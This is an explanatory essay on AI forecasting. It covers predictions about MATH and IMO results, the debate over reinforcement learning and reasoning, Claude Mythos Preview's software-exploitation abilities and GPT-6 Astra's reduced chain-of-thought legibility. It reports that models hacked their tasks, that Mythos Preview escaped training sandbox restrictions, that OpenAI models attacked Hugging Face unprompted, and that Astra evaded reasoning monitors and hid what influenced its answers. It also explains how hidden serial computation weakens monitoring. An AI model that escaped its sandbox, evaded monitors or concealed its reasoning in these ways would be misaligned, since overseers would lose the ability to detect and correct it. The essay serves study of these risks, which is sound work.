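In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had created the MATH dataset, paid forecasters to predict the best score on it. They expected 12.7% by June 2022, 21% by June 2023 and 52% by June 2025. Minerva's score of 50.3% came out on the last day of June 2022, so the field made almost four years of expected progress in one year. Steinhardt had thought even the 2025 forecast surprisingly high, and someone had told his group the dataset was pointless because its problems were so far beyond any model.

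In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) checks his own July 2022 forecast. The best score in June 2023 was 69.6%, slightly below his median. Because he had published his reasons, he could also check his explanation of how progress would happen. He had named several sources of improvement, including larger models and better chains of thought, and most had contributed, but he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more text.

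Steinhardt also misjudged how chains of thought would help. The new record came from an OpenAI team that had adapted GPT-4. To prepare the model, they had it write solutions to training problems, kept the ones that reached the right answer, and trained it on those. They meant this only to teach it a tidy format. Steinhardt suspects it also made the model more accurate, since a similar technique had raised another model's score on GSM8K from 74% to 82%. His forecast had allowed for a gain of that size from chains of thought, but he had probably expected it to come from better ways to use a finished model.

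This preparatory step, public by May 2023, resembled one round of the training behind R1. Eric Zelikman and colleagues had already published a repeated version in 2022 as STaR. Their model wrote out reasoning, was trained on the reasoning that led to right answers, and repeated the process. They described the route in enough detail to identify it, which most forecasters did not, but this did not amount to a confident forecast that it would reach Olympiad level.

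### Gold without a proof assistant

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts from a 2022 tournament with what happened. The 169 participants were experts in various fields and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records on other questions. An AI system reached IMO gold in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. The superforecasters' median date was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. Superforecasters gave the eventual result on MATH a 9.3% chance, and experts 21.4%. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not cautious about all new technology.

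*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records a smaller forecast with more of the reasoning behind it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, put it above 16%. They had the IMO Grand Challenge in mind, and Christiano thought both were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. A commenter who had been on the jury of a harder contest expected dedicated solvers to handle most of the geometry and some of the algebra and number theory. In April 2024, another commenter thought the hybrid geometry systems had put Yudkowsky on course to win the bet. Yudkowsky did win, but because of models that used neither a geometry engine nor the proof assistant Lean.

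Christiano had also written that if he lost, his probability of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt rise in the power of AI, would go from 30% to perhaps 50%. Gold by 2025 would suggest to him that progress depended more on engineering effort and on what people chose to work on than on smooth scaling. That conclusion was sensible if the medal came from a sudden investment in theorem proving, which had attracted little money, but it is much less clear that he should draw it from a medal won by general-purpose models at two of the best-funded laboratories in the world.

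Google attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems with a version of Gemini Deep Think, and OpenAI used an experimental model. Each model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, exactly enough for gold. Both worked from the official problem statements and wrote proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. IMO coordinators graded Google's proofs, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's.

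*OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) collects statements from OpenAI's researchers. Alexander Wei attributed the gold medal result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation per problem, rather than methods made for the contest. Noam Brown said that the new model worked on a problem for hours, compared with seconds for o1, and that the result surprised even many researchers at OpenAI. Google's model had more specific help from a collection of good solutions and some general tips on approaching IMO problems (Luong and Lockhart).

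A proof can run to several pages, so a program cannot grade it by comparing one number with another. Brown said that OpenAI had developed techniques for tasks that are hard to check, but did not explain them. DeepSeek published one possible answer in November 2025. It trained a second model to grade proofs, used those grades as the reward, and also reached gold standard on the 2025 problems. This method is less certain than an exact check and again relies on a learned model for the reward, though this one checks for errors instead of predicting what people like.

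Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than anything any system had solved. This is a good reason not to treat the medals as a sudden jump in ability. It is less relevant to how the models earned them, because a year earlier DeepMind had needed Lean, human translators and several days of computation to score seven points fewer.

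### Does the training create reasoning or find it?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new ways of reasoning or makes it do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If it has probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, then

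pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Take a test with two problems. The base model solves the easier one on 20% of attempts and the harder one on 1%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the easier one on 90% of attempts and never solves the harder one. Averaged over both problems, the scores are:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 45.0% |
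| 4 | 31.5% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 56.0% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 50.0% |

Yue and colleagues found this kind of pattern in real models. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but with enough attempts the base models caught up and sometimes overtook them. They concluded that the training methods of the time did not produce fundamentally new reasoning patterns. They suggested that the models might explore too little, or might need to interact with an environment over many turns. In 2025, Zichen Liu and colleagues added some support by finding that DeepSeek's base model already wrote "aha" remarks and self-corrections before any reinforcement learning.

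One objection is that many attempts allow many lucky guesses. An AIME answer is one of 1,000 numbers, so random guessing would produce at least one right answer in 1,000 attempts about 63% of the time. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, and the trained model they studied then stayed ahead of its base model however many attempts they allowed. *ProRL* (2025), a paper from Nvidia, reported that much longer training on more varied tasks enabled models to solve some problems that the base model failed every time.

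*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts the result for standard training and explains where the limit comes from. If all eight attempts in a group fail, none is better than the group's average, and the model learns nothing from them. When a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, less than 0.1% of groups contain a success. If practice on easier problems first raises the rate to one in 20, about a third of groups contain one, and the model can learn from those. The paper argues that a suitable sequence of problems can extend what the model is able to solve, which would make the limit a feature of the standard training method and not of reinforcement learning in general.

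Part of the dispute is about what counts as an ability the base model already has. A language model gives every possible string of tokens some probability, so in a trivial sense the base model can already write every proof. But a proof that it would write only once in 10³⁰ attempts is new for practical purposes. Anyone who claims that training only brings out existing abilities therefore needs to say how many attempts the base model gets.

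With such a number, the claim is useful to safety planners. If it holds for a given kind of training, testers can give a base model several hundred attempts at a dangerous task to see whether reinforcement learning might soon make it succeed reliably. The replies to Yue and colleagues suggest that this test will miss some abilities, especially when developers train for a long time or arrange the problems carefully.

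### Scaling or a new method

Pachocki regards reasoning models as part of scaling. He calls new algorithms "discoveries along the path of scaling" and says that progress in algorithms tends to go with access to computing power. He is not a neutral judge, because OpenAI reorganised its research around that belief in about 2017, but the way reasoning models are trained lends his view some support. The training works only if the base model sometimes succeeds. A model like GPT-2 would have failed at almost every competition problem, so it would have had almost nothing to learn from.

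Larger pretraining runs alone had not produced anything close to o1's score on the AIME. DeepSeek put the cost of R1's reinforcement learning at $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for training the base model. Someone extrapolating GPT-3's loss curve would not have predicted that so little further training could change a model's behavior so much. The low cost fits the view that pretraining had already supplied most of R1's ability.

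The argument also affects how to judge the 2022 survey in which few language researchers expected scaled-up versions of existing techniques to solve every important problem in their field. Language models and reinforcement learning were both existing techniques, but hardly anyone had combined them in this way. It seems fairest to say that scale made the method possible but that a forecast based on scale alone would have missed it. Using the same computation for more pretraining would not have had the same effect.

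### Formal proof as the check

Progress after 2025 was faster than most forecasters expected, though a few had expected too much. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecast by Aidan McLau, an AI developer, that one of OpenAI's o-series models would probably solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. These are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize, and none of the models solved one. In November 2025 the experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a median probability of 60% that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040.

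In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Several AI systems had scored a perfect 42 at the IMO that summer, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). The writer of that post had predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal during the year. After AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, the writer first thought the prediction had clearly failed, but on closer inspection found the case more ambiguous.

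Formal proof has returned in a different role, as a way to check the work of language models, which can now produce long arguments faster than mathematicians can read them. If a proof is written in Lean, a computer can do much of the checking. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in November 2026 that about 45% of a large batch of AI-written papers from OpenAI had come with code for this purpose. Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to make sure that the statement means what it should. A careless translation can turn a hard problem into an easy one. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean if the numbers are natural numbers, which can't be negative.

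Models that reason in words can make mistakes at any step, and they can apply the same habits to a contract, a laboratory protocol or a stranger's computer network. A planner in 2021 who expected machine reasoning to arrive through formal proof might have been reassured that every step would be valid and that the ability would stay within subjects people had translated into symbols. That planner would have followed the growth of Lean's library of theorems and the progress of a few specialist programs.

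Most of those subjects have no equivalent of Lean. Pachocki says that current training generally improves easily measured abilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify. Programming is among the easier abilities to measure, because a computer can run a program and test whether it works.

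## Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws in Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that was far better than the company's earlier models at finding security flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the model to do this. The company did not release the model to the public, but offered it to organisations that maintain important software.

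A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program's code that lets someone make the program do something it should not. An exploit is a working attack that uses the flaw. An attacker needs both, while a defender can often fix a flaw without building an exploit for it.

Earlier attempts to automate this work were more specialised. In 2016 DARPA held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in which machines had to find, exploit and patch flaws without human help. The teams built systems for analysing programs. The winner, Mayhem, combined fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs to find ones that crash it, with a mathematical method for working out which inputs reach which parts of the code. The contest is evidence of what specialists were building, though not of what most of them expected.

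### Comparisons with Claude Opus 4.6

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then. In one test, the models had to write working exploits for flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found in Firefox 147. Another test gave them about 7,000 starting points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst failure they could cause, from a simple crash (level 1) to complete control of the program (level 5). The table also includes CyberGym, in which a model must reproduce known flaws from a description, and ExploitGym, a harder test that became available in May.

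| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for Firefox 147 | 2 | 181 |
| Open-source targets, complete control | 0 | 10 |
| CyberGym, known flaws reproduced | 67% | 83% |
| ExploitGym, flaws exploited out of 898 | 15 | 157 |

Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6 much more at exploiting flaws than at finding them. At the two lowest levels of the open-source test, Mythos Preview caused 595 failures, a little over twice the roughly 250 to 275 that Opus 4.6 caused. But Opus 4.6 got past level 2 only once.

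The Firefox result is less dramatic than it sounds. Almost every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws, and the test left out some of the browser's defences, according to Anthropic's system card, its report on the model's abilities and risks. When the testers removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably.

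Anthropic also used the model on current software and reported thousands of serious flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, was 27 years old. The search that found it took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. Outsiders could check little of this at first, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and Anthropic was keeping the details secret until developers fixed them.

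The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 73% of AISI's expert-level challenges. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to take over and which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

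The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access. The model failed on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system. In May a newer snapshot of the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI results quoted in ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

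### General improvement or security training?

Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". They attributed the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. They also pointed out that whatever makes a model better at repairing flaws makes it better at exploiting them.

Four days later, Beren Millidge (2026) proposed a different explanation in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*. Millidge, an AI researcher with no inside information, called his post highly speculative. He suspected that Mythos Preview was the first model seriously trained with reinforcement learning to attack and defend software.

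Part of Millidge's argument is that the task suits this kind of training well. Checking that an attack has worked is much easier than devising one, and there is an enormous amount of free software online to practise on. Anthropic already had the isolated environments it used to train models on programming. It had also been testing its models' security skills for safety reasons, and he thought it could easily have turned those tests into training tasks.

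Millidge also pointed out that Mythos Preview had improved enormously at security, substantially at programming and less at most other things. In his experience, more pretraining brings broad but modest gains, and a sharp rise in one subject usually means that somebody trained the model for it.

This second argument is weaker than it looks, because an exploit may need many steps that all have to work. A general gain in reliability could then look like a sudden leap, with a smaller effect on tasks that have fewer steps. The same thing happens on tests that count an answer only if every token is correct. This could explain the jump from 2 to 181 on Firefox.

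Millidge did not discuss Anthropic's denial and wrote that, as far as he could tell, the company had never directly said where the skill came from. Carlini and colleagues had done so on the day of the announcement. Their statement deserves more weight than an outsider's guess, but its use of "explicitly" leaves open the possibility that a large collection of programming tasks included finding and fixing security flaws, even if nobody chose those tasks to teach the skill.

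A model could also pick up the skill by cheating. Developers run training tasks inside restricted environments, and Mythos Preview sometimes got around the restrictions during training. If that helped it earn reward, training would have unintentionally strengthened some of the skills attackers use.

The two explanations overlap. Millidge thought that Anthropic's earlier work on programming had given the model the occasional successes that reinforcement learning needs, so general improvement matters in his account too. The explanations differ on whether Anthropic then added training aimed at security.

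### Evidence from later models

Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing a list of the model's training tasks, or by testing snapshots from different stages of training. A steady rise in the skill alongside general programming ability would support the company's account, while a jump when security tasks were added would support Millidge's. The best experiment would be to train the same base model twice, once with the security tasks and once without.

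Outsiders cannot do any of this, because the training tasks and snapshots are trade secrets. The system card's short description of training does not mention security. The card attributes the model's overall gains to specific advances by human researchers, but Anthropic considers the details too sensitive to publish and has shared further details only with external reviewers.

Later models come closest to such an experiment. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, from July 2026, says that the company "intentionally avoided" training Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on security tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares both with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview:

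| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source targets, complete control | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147, attempts with a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |

ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' scripts, with several attempts at each.

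The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is the most informative. Anthropic says it kept security tasks out of both models' training, yet the success rate on Firefox rose about sixfold. This is good evidence that general improvement can produce a large jump in exploitation skill, as Anthropic said had happened with Mythos Preview. It is not conclusive, because Opus 5 was trained partly on text generated by other models and could have picked up some security skill from it.

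Mythos 5 was barely better than Opus 5 at finding flaws but clearly better at exploiting them. Security training would explain this, but so would greater general capability, since the models differ in other ways too. AISI found a smaller gap when it tested an early snapshot of Opus 5. The snapshot took over The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts, and AISI judged it about as capable as both Mythos models of attacking a small, weakly defended network.

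ITPro reports that Anthropic tried to reduce the cybersecurity skills of an earlier model, Opus 4.7, during training. The later models suggest that general improvement could account for much of Mythos Preview's skill at finding and exploiting flaws, and that training choices can still raise or lower that skill, especially at exploitation.

### How far ahead of trend it was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tried to measure how unusual the jump was by combining about fifteen security tests, most of them measuring exploitation, into a single index. This was difficult because developers test their models on different things, and an easy test can't distinguish between two strong models.

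Epoch AI's general index, which it adapted for this purpose, handles the problem by estimating an ability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* and steepness *a* for each test. In its basic form, it assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−*a*(*C* − *D*))

and looks for the values that best fit all the known scores together. Suppose one model has an ability of 3 and another has 5, and *a* is 1 for both tests:

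| Test | Model with ability 3 | Model with ability 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy test, difficulty 0 | 95% | 99% |
| Hard test, difficulty 4 | 27% | 73% |

Someone who saw only the easy test would think the models were nearly equal. Some people thought OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview partly because they used many tests on which the models scored close to the maximum. Epoch AI adds that some of the published results came from an early internal snapshot of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than from the stronger version that Anthropic's partners received in April.

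Epoch AI expressed a model's lead in months by drawing a straight line through the abilities of leading models since early 2025. If the line was at 3.25 when the stronger model in the example came out, and was rising by 0.25 a month, it would take 7 months to reach that model's ability, so the model would be 7 months ahead. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13, and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5.

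A planner who had extended the trend would therefore have expected this level of exploitation around November 2026 instead of April. That error is serious for someone scheduling repairs to a bank's software, but small compared with that of the forecasters who expected an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medal in 2035. The trend was also hard to estimate. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of security task a model could complete was doubling every 8 months, but by February it had revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether a new, faster one had begun.

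In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz says the model did not break the trend after allowing for its larger size and the time that had passed. He adds that developers' renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a break in itself, the kind of change the National Academies warned forecasters about.

It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Epoch AI counted the high-severity and critical flaws recorded by 21 organisations, and the number was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model. A 262% rise means about 3.6 times as many flaws, and an older model might have found as many if the organisations had spent 3.6 times as much on searching, assuming that the number of flaws found rises in proportion to spending.

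The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Curl is a single, unusually well-checked program, so this result is weak evidence about neglected software. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in this area were fewer false alarms overall and better judgement of which flaws were serious, both of which save human reviewers a lot of time.

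The published figures are also inconclusive. Epoch AI cites an Anthropic test in which Mythos Preview found flaws in 76.7% of targets and Opus 4.8 in 61.5%, which would be a modest difference. Anthropic's later system card gives Opus 4.8 38.5% on what appears to be the same test, which would mean Mythos Preview found flaws in about twice as many targets. The two figures for Opus 4.8 add up to 100%, so one of them may be the share of targets where it failed.

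### Restricting access and forecasting rivals

Anthropic could decide how to respond to the skill without knowing where it came from. Its staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February, and their tests showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws with little help. Anthropic says that it restricted the model because of these findings, and that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, did not require this. Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that skill at exploitation was one of the main reasons for the restriction. Anthropic covered the risk that the model itself might misbehave in a separate *Alignment Risk Update* (2026).

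The restricted release, called Project Glasswing, gave defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the partners, and says that more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations.

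How much time defenders had depended partly on how the model had acquired the skill. If Millidge was right, the scarce ingredient was a set of training tasks, which other developers could build without unusual amounts of computing power. He expected existing open models, which anyone can download and train further, to reach similar levels within a year. A planner who agreed with him would watch for people building or selling such tasks. A developer could also hold the skill back by leaving such tasks out of training.

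If Anthropic was right, any developer that makes its models much better at programming will also make them better at attacking software, even unintentionally. In that case, planners should watch general programming scores and rivals' access to computing power, and expect less protection from leaving security tasks out of training. The results for Opus 5 support this view for finding flaws, where it nearly matched Mythos 5.

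In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available in 6 to 12 months, close to Millidge's estimate. A government could have accepted either forecast and still restricted the wrong thing. The nearest rival was closer than either date. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) cited a source who said that OpenAI was finishing a similar model for a small set of companies.

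In June, Anthropic released a stronger model for general use as Fable 5, with safeguards that block security tasks. It gave a small number of trusted partners the same model without those safeguards, as Mythos 5. Their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, did at least as well on the company's security tests, and Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of them. In October, the company replaced its earlier arrangements with three levels of access for security professionals.

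OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra, the model that does part of its reasoning without writing it down, as Critical for cybersecurity. This is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. Under the 2025 version of the framework, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. Both conditions concern what the model can do, so OpenAI can apply them without knowing how the model learned to do it.

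## Reasoning that need not be written down: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported the same day that its written reasoning was a much poorer guide to what the model was doing than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Several AI developers had come to depend on reading such reasoning to catch misbehaviour, because language models seemed unable to think through anything difficult without writing it down. This time, a change in how models reason weakened a safety measure already in use.

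### Why difficult reasoning had to be readable

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), which has about 40 authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, made the case for this measure. Its argument builds on the fact that a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, in a stack of layers. Each layer can use results from the layers below it, including results for earlier tokens, but not from the layers above. At the top of the stack the model chooses a token, which goes back in at the bottom as input for the next one. If a line of reasoning has more steps than the stack can fit, some intermediate results have to pass through the tokens.

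From this they derived what they called the externalized reasoning property. For sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and people can normally understand what it writes there. The network's design makes the writing necessary, but the writing is readable only because of a habit that models pick up from human text during pretraining.

A developer can then have a second AI system, called a monitor, read the reasoning and flag anything suspicious. This had already worked, because models that cheated on a task often wrote something like "Let's hack" first. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring actions and answers alone.

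Models often write down reasoning that they could have done silently, and Korbak and colleagues cautioned that this tendency might disappear. They also noted that some dangerous actions need little reasoning, and that even when a harmful plan needs a lot, the part the model writes down could look harmless.

OpenAI relied heavily on the argument. Pachocki calls chain-of-thought monitoring the company's primary bet for checking whether a model's good behaviour carries over to situations unlike its training. He says OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users mainly to avoid pressure to make it look acceptable. Anthropic has used the same premise in its safety arguments.

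In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. In *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, Kahn (2026) cites the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who said that reading the models' written reasoning was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened.

### Counting the steps nobody can read

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, quantified the argument by measuring opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that a model can do between one readable output and the next. Only steps that have to happen in sequence count, so a million calculations done in parallel add one step.

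If each layer counts as one step, a model with 100 layers can do about 100 steps in a row before it writes a token. If it runs its layers twice for each token, it can do 200. If it runs them once per token but writes 1,000 tokens, it can do about 100,000 steps in a row, and a reader sees a new token after every 100. A model that ran its layers 1,000 times without writing anything could also do about 100,000 steps, but all of them would be hidden.

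| Design | Longest unreadable stretch | Steps in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 layers, writes a token every round | 100 | 100,000 |
| 100 layers run twice, writes a token every round | 200 | 200,000 |
| 100 layers, writes nothing until the end | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The real measure is finer, because a layer is a vague unit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues break each layer down into simple operations that combine at most two numbers. Adding eight numbers then takes three steps: four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. In general, adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up. For the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, which has 27 billion weights, they calculated a depth of at most

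11,322 + 20 × log₂ *T*

where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, log₂ *T* is 17 and the depth is 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps. These are upper limits, because there may always be a shorter way to calculate the same result.

Depth limits how many steps a model can take in a row, but it doesn't measure how much each step achieves. So two models of equal depth can differ greatly in how much reasoning they can do without writing it down, just as two people can differ in how much mental arithmetic they can do in ten seconds.

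In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for deciding which outputs count as readable, based mainly on whether the model first learned to use its tokens by imitating material people can understand. A developer can apply this rule before training begins, but a chain of thought still counts as readable if later training turns it into gibberish. They also found that opaque serial depth in openly available models has grown slowly in recent years, which suggests that developers had mostly increased serial reasoning by having models write more.

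### Running the same layers again

Recurrent depth, or looping, is a way to get more steps out of the same layers. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, explains it with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026:

1. The model converts the text into lists of numbers, one list for each token.
2. It passes these through a stack of 22 layers.
3. Instead of choosing a token at the top, it sends the results back to the first layer and runs the whole stack again with the same weights.
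4. After the second pass it chooses a token, adds it to the text and starts on the next one.

The model runs 44 layers' worth of steps but stores the weights of only 22. It therefore needs less memory than a model with 44 separate layers, but about as much computation. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass brought only small gains and slowed training. Other designs loop more. ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times, for 192 steps. A research model from 2025 has two ordinary layers, then four that it loops, then two more, and whoever runs it can choose the number of loops. With 32 loops, it does 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 steps for each token. More loops improved its results in mathematics and programming, but on an easier test, loops beyond about the eighth made little difference.

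Looped models still write tokens, and they can still write out a chain of thought. Another family of designs feeds the network's final internal state straight back in as the next input, so the model can reason for many rounds without producing a word. Researchers often call this full form of latent reasoning "neuralese". It is the last row of the table above.

Looping doesn't necessarily make a model deeper than its rivals. Redwood Research, the safety organisation where Sheffield and colleagues work, points out that running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 120 layers once. But developers can easily increase the number of passes, and each extra pass lengthens the stretch of computation that nobody can read.

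### From March to September 2026

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, reports low scores on CoT-Control, a test that gives a model an ordinary problem along with an instruction about its reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. Low scores are reassuring because a model that can reshape its reasoning on request might also be able to reshape it when it has something to hide.

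OpenAI tested 13 models, and their scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control. Control fell with longer reasoning and with more reinforcement learning. In one small open model, it dropped more than tenfold during training.

OpenAI concluded that this kind of control was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time. It admitted it didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low, and proposed to keep running the test as an early warning.

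The warning came within six months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these results, including some from AISI:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about its reasoning (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed instructions about its reasoning (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Mathematics time horizon without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

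OpenAI's figures in the first row cover reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, because short reasoning is easier to control. GPT-5.5 Thinking, a slightly older model, scored 1.7% at that length. The time horizon is how long a person takes to solve competition problems that the model solves half the time. Astra's was almost nine times as long as Sol's. AISI warned that this estimate may be too high, because some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, and that it had limited time for testing.

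The 2025 premise that a transformer has to write down its reasoning for "sufficiently difficult" tasks is still literally true. But if AISI's estimate is roughly right, mathematics problems now reach that difficulty at about 31 minutes of human work, up from about 4.

OpenAI also measured how accurately monitors could judge Astra's behavior when it had not been asked to hide anything. In each test, Astra does a task and a monitor answers a question about what it did, such as whether a hint influenced Astra's answer. The score combines how often the monitor detects the behavior when it occurred with how often it correctly reports that the behavior did not occur, so a monitor that flags everything gets no credit.

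Monitors that saw only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol at most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less and often left out the evidence that the monitors needed. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more, but not on every test. In one exception, testers added a patient's opinion to a medical question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning justified them on apparently independent grounds. Its final answers, however, acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did.

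Monitors given only actions and answers did better with Astra than with Sol, though OpenAI thinks quirks of the tests explain part of this improvement. Monitors given everything generally did worse with Astra. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it was much better than Sol at evading monitors given only the reasoning, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors too.

OpenAI released Astra because its other tests showed that the model was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay from September 2026, objects that some of OpenAI's evidence for Astra's good behaviour comes from reading Astra's reasoning. The objection is fair, because fewer flags may mean less misbehaviour, less visible misbehaviour,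 or both. It is weaker against results that testers can confirm from the model's actions.

### Looping, ability or training

Looping was the first public explanation. Shortly before the release, the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used this technique, also called recurrent depth, and that it would leave less of such models' thinking visible.

Pachocki replied on social media that the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He said that monitoring was getting harder for reasons unrelated to architectural changes. According to Kahn, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. However, *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes The Information's article. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses some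 form of looping, but notes that OpenAI has not officially confirmed it and that a model could be twice as deep as GPT-4 simply by having more layers.

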